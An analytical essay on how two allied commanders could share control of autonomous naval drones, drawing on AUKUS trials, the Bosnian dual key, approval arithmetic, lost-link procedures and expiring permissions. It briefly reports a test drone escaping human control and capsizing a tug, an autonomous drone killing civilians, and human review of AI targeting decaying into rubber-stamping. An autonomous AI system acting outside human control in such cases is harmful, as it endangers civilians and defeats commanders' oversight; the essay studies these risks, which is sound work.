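Most trials of shared control have tested something easier than a request from one commander to another. In November 2018, defence scientists from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States tested a control system called Allied IMPACT at Jervis Bay in Australia. The tests were part of Autonomous Warrior, which SLDinfo's *Autonomous Warrior 2018* (2019) describes as combining an industry exhibition, scientific trials and exercises with equipment already in service.

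Allied IMPACT lets an operator control several vehicles with a "play", a ready-made plan for a task such as searching an area. The operator picks a play, adjusts the details and starts it. Young and Kott contrast this with giving each robot its own task in turn. H and M could also use plays for requests, with H asking for a known play at a given place and time.

*Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) describes two sets of trials. In six live trials, an experienced operator used the system to deal with smugglers, protect a unit and respond to an attack on a base, while seven military specialists watched and rated the system. The specialists operated it themselves in seven simulated trials, each an hour long with 35 tasks.

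One operator managed 17 vehicles, six of them real. On average the operators completed more than 92 per cent of the mission and took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder. They took an average of 69 seconds to answer commanders' questions and got more than 95 per cent of the answers right. The workload was acceptable, though operators dropped some less valuable tasks. Trust in the system varied, but six of the seven specialists saw great value in the concept.

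An attack craft at 40 knots covers just over a nautical mile in 100 seconds, so this would be fast enough for much of what H wants but too slow for the last mile. Pongracic and colleagues report no comparison with operators using ordinary controls, so it is hard to say how much of the speed came from the system. The trials also put every vehicle under one operator, and none of the measures concerned requests between commanders, refusals or broken promises. Pongracic and colleagues count the merging of tactical and operational control among the benefits, but H and M can't have that while they remain separate.

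### The AUKUS exercises

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States formed in 2021. Its exercise series, Maritime Big Play, has tested whether the three navies can operate one another's uncrewed vehicles. The three countries deployed about 30 uncrewed systems at Jervis Bay in October 2024. The Royal Navy (2024) reported that a system called Strike Net let British operators control American and Australian vehicles, and let American and Australian operators control British ones. All three countries also used observations from Bluebottle, an Australian survey boat.

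In July 2025, operators in Australia controlled Excalibur, a 12-metre uncrewed British submarine, while it was submerged in British waters. The control centre was more than 10,000 miles from the submarine's home in Plymouth, according to the Royal Navy (2025). The Australian Department of Defence (2025) says the Australians could remotely hand control of the mission back to Britain. For H and M, this ability matters more than the distance, because a commander is unlikely to lend a vehicle without a reliable way to get it back.

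In the Excalibur test, someone in Australia operated a British vehicle with British consent. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (2026) describes this as proof that the partners can "assume command of each other's assets". The test showed less than that, because there is no sign that Britain gave up its responsibility for Excalibur or its right to take it back.

The next large exercise began in late 2025 off Australia's east coast. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) says the exercise included a strike on a distant target by an Australian one-way attack drone, and that the series helps the partners develop common, open standards. In 2026, the three navies want to add a shared approach to control software and a joint environment for simulating operations.

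The 2026 exercise off San Diego ran from 5 to 25 October and involved more than 40 technologies, according to The Vanguard USA's *AUKUS partners test 40-plus autonomous, crewed systems*. The exercise covered submarine hunting, strikes, resupply under threat and work on the seabed. Britain led the submarine hunting and brought 13 uncrewed surface vessels and four underwater gliders, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats*.

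Three American Corsair boats also took part. They carried spare parts to a pier without communications and joined other uncrewed boats and aircraft in a mission that all three countries ran together. El Español's *EEUU, Reino Unido y Australia ensayan con drones navales Corsair* (2026) reports that the manufacturer's own software ran the boats from inside a common control system. A British company showed software that assigns tasks among underwater vehicles. A consultant at the company, quoted in Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026), said the software lets the vehicles cooperate with less direction from a headquarters, which helps when communications are poor. M could use such software inside the force without changing anything for H.

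Australia, Japan and the United States ran a related experiment during the exercise Keen Sword in Japan. Australian Defence Magazine's *Trilateral experiment tests autonomous maritime systems* (2026) describes how a Japanese underwater vehicle sent its position to an Australian relay on the same underwater network. The relay passed it to an American gateway and from there to an American ground station, and a command then travelled back to the vehicle. The three countries' equipment can therefore carry a request from one country to another's vehicle, but it is unclear whether Japan could have refused this command.

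The official accounts of all these exercises are mostly announcements of success. They leave out how long handovers took, what share of attempts failed and how many requests partners turned down, and they include no case in which two navies wanted the same vehicle. They are good evidence that allies can operate each other's machines when everybody has agreed beforehand.

### Lending a vehicle

Lending makes sense when H would otherwise have to send repeated requests. Suppose H wants to follow a suspicious boat with one of M's aircraft, and M's staff need 20 seconds to answer each request for a change of course. If setting up a loan takes a minute, the loan is quicker when H needs more than three changes.

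M's staff would first tell H the aircraft's fuel, faults and coded limits. They would then authorise H's key for that one aircraft, for steering and the camera only, until 03:20. The aircraft's own software should store the end time, so that the aircraft stops accepting H's steering at 03:20 even if everyone has forgotten about the loan. H's operator would send a harmless command, such as to circle, and the aircraft would report to both headquarters that H is now steering it. M's staff would remain in charge of the aircraft until both headquarters have that report.

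M's limits stay in force during the loan. If the suspicious boat enters neutral waters, the aircraft does not follow it across the border, and H's screen should show why so that the operator doesn't suspect a fault. The authority table needs a row for the loan, which could make H answerable for where the aircraft goes and M for its condition. M also keeps the right to approve any attack.

Returning the aircraft needs as much planning as lending it. H may have taken it up to 2,000 feet, among H's own helicopters, and it has to descend below 1,000 feet before it flies to M's waiting area. M may also need it back before 03:20. If so, the aircraft must immediately show H's operator that M has taken over. Otherwise the operator may think the suspicious boat is still under watch after the camera has turned away.

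## Settling conflicting orders

At 02:40 H triggers the order that sends the ten reserved boats to the right of the convoy. Ten seconds later M's government tells M to bring every boat home, and M signs the recall. The authority table permits both orders, so each of the ten boats now has two valid orders and can follow only one. Unless somebody has chosen a rule for this case, the boats will do whatever their programmers happened to write.

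Orders can conflict even when no single vehicle receives contradictory ones. Suppose H orders the convoy and the frigates to switch off their lights and radars to hide from the enemy in the dark, while M puts four aircraft above the convoy with their radars on to find attack craft early. Both plans are lawful and either might work alone, but together they fail because the aircraft's signals lead the enemy to the convoy while the frigates' own radars are off. Software that looks for contradictory orders misses this conflict because each vehicle has one clear order.

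One commander may also veto the other's attack, as H does by aborting M's shot when a ferry appears behind the target. M's staff may believe that the ferry is out of danger and that the target is about to hit a tanker. One of the two orders has to take precedence within seconds, and people may die if it is the wrong one.

### Five rules

Having a boat obey the order it received last works when M corrects a mistake, for instance by ordering a course of 080 degrees a moment after ordering 090. It fails when a message is late. If H's order of 02:40:00 is delayed by a busy relay until 02:40:25, a boat that has already received M's recall of 02:40:10 will go back to the older order. Boats should therefore compare the times at which the officers signed their orders, which requires the two headquarters' clocks to agree. Even then, two officers who disagree can keep reissuing their orders, and the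 boat will follow whichever was signed last.

If the owner's order takes priority, the recall overrides the order to cross. This is the right result, because M's government never gave up its authority over the boats. But if M, as the boat's owner, could overrule H's abort, the safety of the ferry's passengers would depend on M having seen the ferry.

Following the most restrictive order works well when the limits are of the same kind. If H allows 10 knots near the fishing pier and M allows 15, a boat doing 8 satisfies both. The rule fails when the limits point in opposite directions. For example, H may tell a boat to stay west of a line because the frigates will fire to the east of it. If M tells the same boat to stay east because of mines to the west, it cannot obey both orders.

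Referring the matter to a common superior works for the dispute about radars. The coalition commander can hear both staffs the evening before and decide that M's aircraft will keep their radars off until somebody sights an attack craft. The commander can't help with the ferry, because the boat could fire before anyone finished explaining the problem.

The last rule is to require several people to approve. It works for an attack on the enemy's craft in harbour, which the staffs have days to plan. It fails when a craft is 90 seconds from a tanker and one approver is on another call.

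H and M need a different rule for each kind of conflict between orders. An order to hold fire should override an order to attack, and a recall by M's government should override an order to cross. If two orders from the same officer conflict, the one signed later should take precedence. A boat that can't satisfy two limits at once should report both and ask for instructions. Disagreements about plans should go to the coalition commander before the convoy sails.

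### The dual key in Bosnia, 1993 to 1995

During the Bosnian war, United Nations peacekeepers were on the ground and NATO aircraft flew overhead. In 1993 the Security Council declared six besieged towns "safe areas" but sent few troops to protect them. The United States, which had no soldiers there, wanted air strikes against the Bosnian Serbs. Allies with peacekeepers in Bosnia feared that the Serbs would take revenge on those troops. As Boulden recounts in *NATO and the United Nations During UNPROFOR*, NATO's council compromised in August 1993 by requiring both organisations to approve air strikes, an arrangement that became known as the dual key.

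NATO's council held its key and, below the council, so did the American admiral who commanded NATO forces in southern Europe. On the UN side, who held the key depended on the type of attack. In February 1994 the secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, let his representative in Zagreb, Yasushi Akashi, approve close air support anywhere in Bosnia, meaning attacks to defend peacekeepers. Boutros-Ghali kept the decision on air strikes, the larger planned attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Britain had troops in Bosnia, so its government had good reason to know who held the key, yet a minister says in Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament, that Akashi authorised air strikes too. The minister was probably wrong, because the United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999) reports that Akashi declined an offer of that authority in July 1995.

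A request for close air support went from the soldiers under fire to a regional headquarters, then to Sarajevo, then to the force commander in Zagreb and finally to Akashi. NATO sent aircraft while the request was still on its way. The delays came from the UN side. *Responsibility of Command*, a study of the UN and NATO commanders, describes NATO's key as effectively always on for these requests and says that NATO never refused a legitimate one.

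On 12 March 1994 Serb guns fired on French peacekeepers near Bihac. Two attack aircraft arrived within minutes, then a gunship replaced them and circled with one of the guns in its sights. Akashi, who had to approve the attack, consulted Boutros-Ghali in New York and tried to telephone the Bosnian Serb leader. The force commander, General Jean Cot, angrily demanded a yes or a no. Akashi said yes at about midnight, several hours after the request, but the gunship had already left. When it came back, the controllers on the ground could no longer see the gun and would not let the gunship fire.

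Twelve days earlier, NATO fighters had shot down four Serb jets about 15 minutes after first detecting them, because enforcing the ban on flights did not need the UN's key. The comparison makes the dual key look a little worse than it was, because the jets were bombing a town in closed airspace and shooting them down put few NATO or UN people at risk.

The UN promptly approved close air support on 10 and 11 April 1994, when the Serbs attacked Gorazde. The Serbs then detained well over a hundred peacekeepers. On 15 April Akashi balked at a further request, although British soldiers in the town were under fire. The UN also vetoed strikes NATO had recommended for 23 April, as the Los Angeles Times' *Dispute Delays Air Strikes in Bosnia* (1994) reported. The Serbs partly withdrew over the next few days and Gorazde did not fall, so the veto was not clearly a mistake.

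After Gorazde each side wanted to protect its own people. A missile had shot down a British jet as it made repeated low passes in search of a tank, so NATO's commanders preferred larger targets, such as ammunition depots, which their pilots could attack more safely. But the UN's generals expected those attacks to provoke the Serbs most and lead them to retaliate against the peacekeepers. In October the two organisations agreed to authorise several targets for each strike and, in principle, to stop giving the Serbs tactical warning, though NATO (1994) confirmed that the dual key remained. Serb forces took about 400 hostages after air strikes that November. In June 1995 the new force commander, General Bernard Janvier, refused a NATO request to bomb a Serb airbase. Akashi told reporters that Janvier "saw no reason to do it" (The Spokesman-Review).

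The worst failure came at Srebrenica the next month. From 6 to 8 July, Dutch peacekeepers asked for close air support, and officers in Sarajevo turned them down without telling Zagreb. On the evening of 10 July a request reached Janvier, who put it off until morning, partly because it was dark. At about 07:00 on 11 July the Dutch were in their bunkers, expecting a massive air strike, while their superiors were waiting for them to report a new attack. The next request did not reach Zagreb until about 11:00, and the UN's investigators could not establish whether an incomplete form, the wrong form or a broken fax line had delayed it. The aircraft, in the air since 06:00, had meanwhile gone back to Italy to refuel.

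Akashi approved the request at 12:17. Two aircraft dropped two bombs at about 14:40, half an hour after a Serb flag went up in the town. Serb forces then murdered thousands of Muslim men and boys. The UN counts at least three refused requests, possibly five.

A single UN key with the same four offices behind it would have been just as slow as the two keys, because NATO was ready to fly throughout. Even prompt air support might not have saved the town. The Dutch commander reported on 9 July that air support was not feasible, because he expected the Serbs to answer with artillery.

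On 26 July Boutros-Ghali gave Janvier the UN's authority over air strikes and close air support, and Janvier could delegate the authority over close air support to the UN commander in Sarajevo. The United Nations' *Letter dated 26 July 1995 from the Secretary-General* (1995) states that the dual key stayed in place, but soldiers now held both keys. When a shell killed 37 people in a Sarajevo market on 28 August, the UN commander there asked for strikes and NATO's commander agreed. The bombing began on 30 August and continued, with a pause, until 14 September.

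Two keys can evidently work when each is held by one person who is free to decide. But the shorter chain of approval only partly explains the success. The governments had also become much more willing to fight after Srebrenica, and Boutros-Ghali had ordered measures to make the peacekeepers harder to take hostage. For H and M, the practical lesson is to count everyone who must approve a decision, including those each signatory has to consult. If M has to ask a minister, who asks a lawyer, an arrangement that formally requires two approvals actually requires four.

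### Pristina and the commissars

In June 1999, as NATO prepared to enter Kosovo, two or three hundred Russian soldiers drove from Bosnia to the airfield at Pristina. NATO's supreme commander, General Wesley Clark, wanted Lieutenant-General Mike Jackson's troops to take the airfield and keep the Russians out. According to The Independent, Jackson replied, "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you." Fox (1999) argues in *Gen. Strangelove and the Wimps* that Jackson did not exactly refuse. The French, American and British contingents had played "red cards", which work like national caveats that a government invokes on the spot.

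Clark then asked Admiral James Ellis, Jackson's American superior, for helicopters. Ellis referred the matter to Washington, where the most senior US officer agreed with his British counterpart not to support the plan. Clark was formally the superior of both Jackson and Ellis, but each also had a superior at home. The refusal did NATO little harm, partly because Hungary and Bulgaria would not let Russian aircraft carry reinforcements through their airspace, as The Irish Times reported in *Jackson tries to put brave face on loss of Kosovo airport*.

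In 1918 the Red Army needed thousands of former tsarist officers whom its leaders did not trust, so it assigned political commissars to countersign their orders. Under the rules of April 1918, commissars who signed an order vouched for its loyalty, not its tactics. Commissars who thought an attack foolish had to let it go ahead and report their objection. They could hold it back only on a well-founded suspicion of treason.

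Many commissars meddled in tactics anyway. The army began returning to single command in 1925, brought dual command back during the purges of 1937, dropped it in 1940, restored it after the German invasion in 1941 and dropped it again in 1942. Roughly, the leadership restored dual command when it feared its officers and dropped it when muddled command worried it more. The narrow signature is worth copying, whatever its value against a coup. H's approval of an attack by M should mean only that none of H's ships is in the way, so that H's staff don't spend 20 seconds debating M's choice of weapon.

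### Why one person may stop an attack

An attack can require two approvals while an abort requires only one, because M can usually order the attack again seconds after a mistaken abort but can't recall a shot. The abort also has to work when M is busy or wrong, so it can't depend on M's consent.

But stopping can also be dangerous. After the two bombs fell at Srebrenica, the Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch prisoners and shell the refugees. The Dutch defence minister telephoned Akashi and asked him to halt the air action because Serb soldiers were too close to the Dutch troops. Akashi felt he had no choice and halted it. This may have saved Dutch lives, and the town had already fallen, but it also showed the Serbs that threatening hostages worked.

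H's abort should mean only "hold fire", so that the boat keeps moving and keeps tracking the attack craft. If the boat instead cut its engines in front of a tanker, it could be hit, since a large tanker may need a mile to stop. If it turned for home before driving off the attack craft, it would leave the convoy open. The abort should also include the reason, such as a nearby ferry or a surrender, so that M can resume the attack as soon as that reason no longer applies.

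The two commanders may also disagree about what silence means. *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008) describes a mode called "auto with veto", in which the machine carries on unless its operator steps in. Silence would permit an attack in this mode, although it blocked one under the dual key. The paper treats the choice of mode as a second level of authority, so the authority table should have a row for that choice, in which M decides after consulting H. Otherwise H might think a boat needed approval to proceed when it would proceed unless someone objected.

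### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose M has a 0.9 probability of reaching each approver in time. Every approver M reaches approves any attack that should go ahead, but also wrongly approves 5 per cent of the attacks that should not. The table below shows the results if the approvers are independent of one another. The last column assumes that M reaches everyone.

| Approvals needed | Justified attack goes ahead | Wrong attack goes ahead |
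|---|---|---|
| One person | 90% | 5% |
| Two out of two | 81% | 0.25% |
| Two out of three | 97.2% | 0.725% |
| Four out of four | 65.6% | 0.0006% |

When two out of two approvers are required, M reaches both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both are wrong with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. With three approvers, M reaches all three with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, so it reaches at least two with probability 0.972. The probability that at least two of the three are wrong is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725.

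The value of a third approver depends on what the approvers have to judge. Suppose that in one night they consider 15 real attack craft and 100 fishing boats. If there are two approvers and both must agree, they fail to approve attacks on about three of the craft and wrongly approve attacks on an average of 0.25 fishing boats. If there are three and any two must agree, they miss less than half a craft on average but wrongly approve attacks on an average of 0.73 fishing boats. M's government might reasonably prefer either rule. The last row resembles the UN's chain in 1995, in which about a third of justified requests would have failed even if nobody had objected.

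If any one of three people can abort an attack, M's force can reach at least one of them 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each wrongly aborts 5 per cent of good attacks, together they abort 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, of them. This is another reason to let H abort only attacks near H's own ships.

All these figures depend on approvers making their errors independently, which is rare in a headquarters. Approvers who look at the same screen share its errors, much as M's aircraft share those of their model. Suppose that four points of each approver's 5 per cent error rate come from faults in what the screen shows. Under the two-out-of-two rule, the approvers will then approve just over 4 per cent of wrong attacks, about 16 times the figure in the table. Adding a third person who looks at the same screen won't help.

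On 10 July 1995, an explosion forced a UN armoured vehicle off the road near Srebrenica. Its unit reported that the town's Muslim defenders had probably thrown a grenade. By 13:00 the officer in charge had concluded that the Serbs had fired on the vehicle, but the first report had already gone up the chain of command, and an official repeated it to the Security Council. A member of the Council asked for a check, but apparently nobody made one. Several levels of review all relied on one mistaken observation.

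A single cause can also make all the approvers unavailable at once. On 8 July, while the Serbs were overrunning a Dutch observation post, Akashi, Janvier and the UN commander for Bosnia were all at a meeting in Geneva, and nobody had told them how serious the attack was. In the strait, a single jammer could cut off all three approvers. If every failure had a shared cause, requiring two approvals out of three would succeed 90 per cent of the time, no better than relying on one person.

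Shared pressure also makes people's decisions less independent. The Dutch minister who telephoned Akashi made similar calls to the head of UN peacekeeping in New York and to his military adviser, a Dutch general. Anyone who asked them for a second opinion would have been asking people under the same pressure as Akashi. M's watch officer is in a similar position, since contradicting M may harm the officer's career.

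For the harbour attack, H and M could require approval from any two of three approvers, who would be an officer on H's staff, the coalition commander's legal adviser and M. One could work from the boats' cameras, another from a frigate's radar and the third from recent reports of civilians in the port. Each should answer before hearing the others, and they should not all depend on one radio network. The staffs can then rehearse with recorded cases and count how often two approvers make the same mistake. If that happens in 4 per cent of cases instead of 0.25 per cent, requiring a second approval adds delay and very little safety.

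## Acting when contact is lost or time is short

A rule for choosing between two orders does not help a boat that receives neither. Suppose the enemy jams the radios at 03:00, when the convoy is in the narrowest part of the strait. M's boats keep moving at 20 metres a second, and what they do next depends on instructions that M's staff loaded before sailing. The boats depend on those instructions in much the same way when the radios work but an attack develops too fast for anyone to review it.

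### What a boat can do without orders

M's staff can choose among six responses, each of which is wrong in some situation.

| Response | What the boat does | When it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Finishes its task | The craft it is attacking has just surrendered by radio |
| Hold | Waits at a set point | The convoy sails on and leaves the boat behind |
| Return | Goes home by a set route | The jammer cuts off all 40 boats, and the convoy loses its escort just before an attack |
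| Disarm | Keeps moving but cannot fire | An attack craft is 90 seconds from a tanker, and no other vessel is in range |
| Follow commander's intent | Chooses whatever seems to serve the stated purpose | Told to keep fast craft away from the tankers, it blocks a lifeboat heading for a burning one |
| Accept another commander | Obeys the next officer on a list | The enemy has stolen that officer's key and is jamming M |

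A boat can combine these, for instance by continuing a search with its gun disarmed. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons included a rule of this kind. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost contact, it could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 version omits this rule, but its definition of semi-autonomous weapons still implies much the same limit.

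An unarmed vehicle can still cause harm. Hehir (2026) reports in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that a drone in a US Navy test escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tug, and the Coast Guard had to rescue the tug's captain.

Letting an armed machine continue is riskier still. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators sent the drone towards the station, where software that could recognise propane tanks chose the target. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded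 before it reached the tanks. The Ukrainians found no remote-control aerials on drones of this kind, so probably nobody could have called it off. The immediate fault seems to have been in the steering rather than the choice of target, but a filling station in a city was a terrible place to send it.

Designers of civilian drones usually plan a series of increasingly drastic responses to lost contact. In *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), the drone hovers during a short outage and flies home if contact doesn't return. If it also loses its navigation, it lands, and as a last resort it stops its engines and opens a parachute. In *DesCert* (2022), the drone goes to a waiting point after three seconds without a signal from the ground and tries for five seconds to reconnect. If that fails, it flies home. A third loss of contact ends the mission even if the link has recovered.

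Those times would be too short for the strait. If each boat lost contact for three seconds once every 20 minutes, the average boat would head home within an hour even though nothing was wrong with it. M's boats already allow 60 seconds before they go to the waiting area, which is more sensible.

The return also needs planning when many vehicles fly home together. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) gives each drone its own altitude for the flight home, based on its identifying number. That works for a dozen drones, but M has 160 aircraft below a ceiling of 1,000 feet, so they would be about six feet apart vertically. Over open water, M could instead use ten layers 100 feet apart, with 16 aircraft following one another in each.

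H also needs to know the plan, since boats that turn for home may come straight through the frigates. Air traffic controllers have had this problem with unmanned aircraft for years. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* notes that manufacturers and operators use different procedures, which makes it harder to predict what an aircraft will do after losing its link. In one procedure that Fern and colleagues tested with controllers, the aircraft turns round one minute after losing its link and retraces its route. A controller who didn't know this might clear another aircraft into its path.

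American air traffic rules address this with a written plan for each aircraft. According to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, the plan should give at least the route, the points where the aircraft will circle, its altitudes, the communications procedures and the places where it can end its flight if nobody can recover it. Controllers must have the plan in its simplest form. H's watch officer should have an equivalent plan for M's force, on one page.

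### Permissions with an end

M can limit what a cut-off boat does by giving it permissions that state a place, a purpose and an expiry time. One for ten of the boats might contain these entries:

- **Action:** attack enemy attack craft.
- **Place:** within two miles of a tanker.
- **Purpose:** protect the tankers, so attack only craft that are closing on one.
- **Condition:** no civilian vessel within 200 metres of the target.
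- **Expiry:** 03:20.
- **Source:** M, version 7.

The staffs can work out the conditions when they rehearse M's advance control directives. They should define the place by distance from the tankers, not from a point on the chart, because the convoy covers four miles in 20 minutes and would soon leave a fixed area. Purpose is the hardest entry to code. "Closing on a tanker" is a rough substitute that radar can check, and it keeps a boat from chasing a craft that has given up. Each boat should count the minutes on its own clock, because an enemy who can fake satellite signals can also fake the time.

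The length of a permission is a compromise between letting a boat fight through jamming and making it stop soon after the enemy surrenders. Suppose M issues permissions for 20 minutes and renews them every five. A boat that loses contact then has between 15 and 20 minutes left, enough to get through a ten-minute jam. But if the enemy surrenders just after the jamming starts, the boat may go on attacking for most of the 20 minutes. With five-minute permissions renewed every minute, it would stop within five minutes, but a ten-minute jam would leave it unable to fire for at least five, long enough for an attack craft to cover more than three miles. M could vary the length by action, letting permission to search last all night, permission to shoot down missiles last for the whole passage, and permission to attack crewed vessels last five minutes.

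A longer permission is safer when it is for a particular target that won't move. According to Just Security, operators in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, selected the target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths even after losing the signal. The parked bombers were likely to stay where the operators had seen them, whereas an attack craft among fishing boats will move.

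Orders without an end date can outlast their purpose even when people carry them out. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant sent to the Philippine island of Lubang in 1944, went on fighting there until 1974, and he and his companions killed as many as 30 islanders. He dismissed leaflets about the end of the war as enemy tricks, and stopped only when his former commander relieved him in person. M's boats would also be right to reject an unsigned message announcing peace, so their permissions need to expire even if no valid message arrives.

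McGeehan, in *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 1*, also favours commanding uncrewed vessels by intent, but accepts that software may misread a new situation. His example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs following preset rules briefly erased a trillion dollars in market value. For M, intent is a good guide to where a boat that has lost contact should search or wait, but a poor basis for a new decision to fire.

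### When a headquarters is lost

If M's control ship sinks, its boats need another commander. When a frigate loses its captain, the crew know which officer aboard is second-in-command, but an autonomous boat can accept orders from a successor only if a technician has loaded that officer's key and a rule for when it becomes valid. The US Navy will need such rules soon. Its Theodore Roosevelt carrier group sailed in October 2026 with an uncrewed surface vessel, according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*.

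M's list could start with a deputy on a different ship, followed by an officer ashore. If M's government agreed, H could come last, with the right to move the boats but not to approve new attacks. H's successor also needs keys. Otherwise, nobody on H's side could abort an attack after the flagship was hit.

Silence alone is a bad reason to change commanders, because jamming can also cause it. The boats could change commanders only after five minutes without a signal from M and a signed message from the deputy taking command. Each change would raise a command number by one. If M holds number 4 and the deputy takes over with number 5, boats that have received number 5 ignore further orders under number 4. If M turns out to be alive, the deputy hands command back under number 6. This prevents the boats from switching back and forth between two officers, although a boat that never received the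 deputy's message will still obey M.

A successor also has to know what the boats are doing, which permissions are in force and what M has promised H. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a test that deliberately killed the program commanding a drone. The drone continued its mission for 243 seconds with no controller attached and reached four more planned points. A second program then joined the mission when it was 96 per cent complete. This was an easier case than a sinking ship, because the server that kept the mission's records survived. M's deputy therefore needs a copy of such records before anything goes wrong.

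### Two groups with different orders

Suppose jamming splits M's boats into a group of 24 that can receive messages from M and a group of 16 that can receive them only from the deputy. All of them have version 7 of the orders. At 03:04 M issues version 8, which keeps every boat west of a headland because H's frigates are about to fire to the east. At 03:05 the deputy, having received nothing from M for five minutes, takes command and issues a different version 8, which sends the 16 boats east to look for mines. Both groups now have valid, signed orders that they treat as current, and the 16 boats are heading into H's line of fire.

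Automatic replanning can make the split worse. The swarm in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* divides a lost drone's search area among the others. If M's boats did this, each group would count the other as lost and spread out to cover the whole area.

While the network is split, M can't have both consistency, where all the boats follow the same orders, and availability, where every group can get new orders when the situation changes. If the 16 boats wait for M, they may have only outdated orders during an attack. If they obey the deputy, the two groups may work against each other. Computer scientists call this limit the CAP theorem, and a faster processor or better AI doesn't remove it.

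One way to keep the orders consistent is to let a new order take effect only when more than half the boats have accepted it, and to let each boat accept only one order with a given number. Any two groups of 21 out of 40 boats have at least two boats in common, since 21 + 21 − 40 = 2, so two different version 8s can't both take effect. M's 24 boats could then adopt M's order, while the deputy's 16 would have to stay with version 7. But the smaller group may be the one beside the tankers, and if the network broke into groups of 15, 15 and 10, no new order could take effect.

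Any group could accept an order to hold fire, slow down or go to the waiting area without that much agreement, because such orders are unlikely to endanger H's ships. An order to enter new water or attack new kinds of target would need a majority. Under this rule the deputy's boats would not have gone east. To keep them useful during a long break in contact, M could let the deputy renew existing permissions once, for ten minutes, without widening them.

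When contact returns, version numbers help the boats find the conflict, provided each order also names its issuer and the version it replaced. Two version 8s that both replaced version 7 must come from a split. The numbers don't show which order is better, and taking the later one might discard the warning about H's guns. Until M or an agreed successor decides, the boats should do only what both orders allow. Expiry times limit the damage if the split lasts. If the attack permissions in version 7 end at 03:20 and the deputy renews them once, no boat in the smaller group can fire under them after 03:30. H still has to allow for boats that haven't heard that a boundary has moved, and the margin along the boundary is there for that purpose.

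### How much can two people review?

With the radios working again, M's software proposes 120 actions an hour, and a person needs 45 seconds to review each one. That makes

120 × 45 = 5,400 seconds,

or 90 minutes of human work every hour. One reviewer could handle only 80 of the 120, and the backlog would grow by 40 an hour. Two reviewers would each be busy for 45 minutes, or 75 per cent of the time.

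Those figures don't allow for surges or hard cases. If 30 of the proposals arrive within five minutes, two reviewers finish about 13 in that time, and the last of the remaining 17 waits more than six minutes. An attack craft covers four miles during that wait. If one proposal in ten takes five minutes instead of 45 seconds, total review time rises to 141 minutes an hour, more than two people can do even without a break.

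Waiting becomes a problem long before reviewers are busy all the time. If proposals arrive at random and review times vary widely around 45 seconds, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 58 seconds before a review starts. The average answer would then take 103 seconds, too long for a craft that is 90 seconds from a tanker. A third reviewer would cut the wait to about seven seconds. Each reviewer would then be idle half the time, which makes quick answers possible but may look wasteful to whoever assigns the staff.

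M can also send the reviewers fewer proposals. If 80 of the proposals are searches and course changes within existing permissions, only the other 40 need human review. Two reviewers could then spend 90 seconds on each, twice as long as before, and still be busy only half the time.

### Does approval mean anything at that speed?

Ukraine's Avengers software, which analyses video from drones and other cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and allocate the ammunition. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief raises the question of when this validation stops being real because exhausted analysts are "rubber-stamping" targets they can't properly check. According to the article, observers have already seen this in other conflicts, including Gaza.

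At 45 seconds each, 12,000 reviews a week take 150 hours. Four people could just about manage that if the work arrived evenly, but it won't, so eight would be more realistic. The short review time is a bigger concern than the workload. Forty-five seconds is probably long enough to confirm that a picture shows a tank, but seldom long enough to find out who is in the house beside it. The weekly total also doesn't show how often analysts approve a bad target.

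Five witnesses testified at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* page lists the erosion of human control among the risks the hearing covered. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, pointed out that a small change in a statistical AI system's input can greatly change its output. A reviewer therefore can't safely assume that a proposal is right just because the system was right about a similar one.

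The commission opened with the story of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Iraq who in 2004 came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. Ellison made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told the squad to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The story shows what human judgement can add, but Ellison was close enough to see the man's face. A reviewer on M's staff, looking at a grainy picture from a boat, might well have approved the shot.

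The testimony gives good reasons to think that approval can become a formality, but little evidence of how often it does. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. An answer may take time, because in May the department's inspector general found that its programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform. Feldstein also cautioned against blaming AI for everything, since it can help verify intelligence. If commanders have already accepted a certain level of civilian harm, the software works within that decision, and a careful reviewer at the end won't change it.

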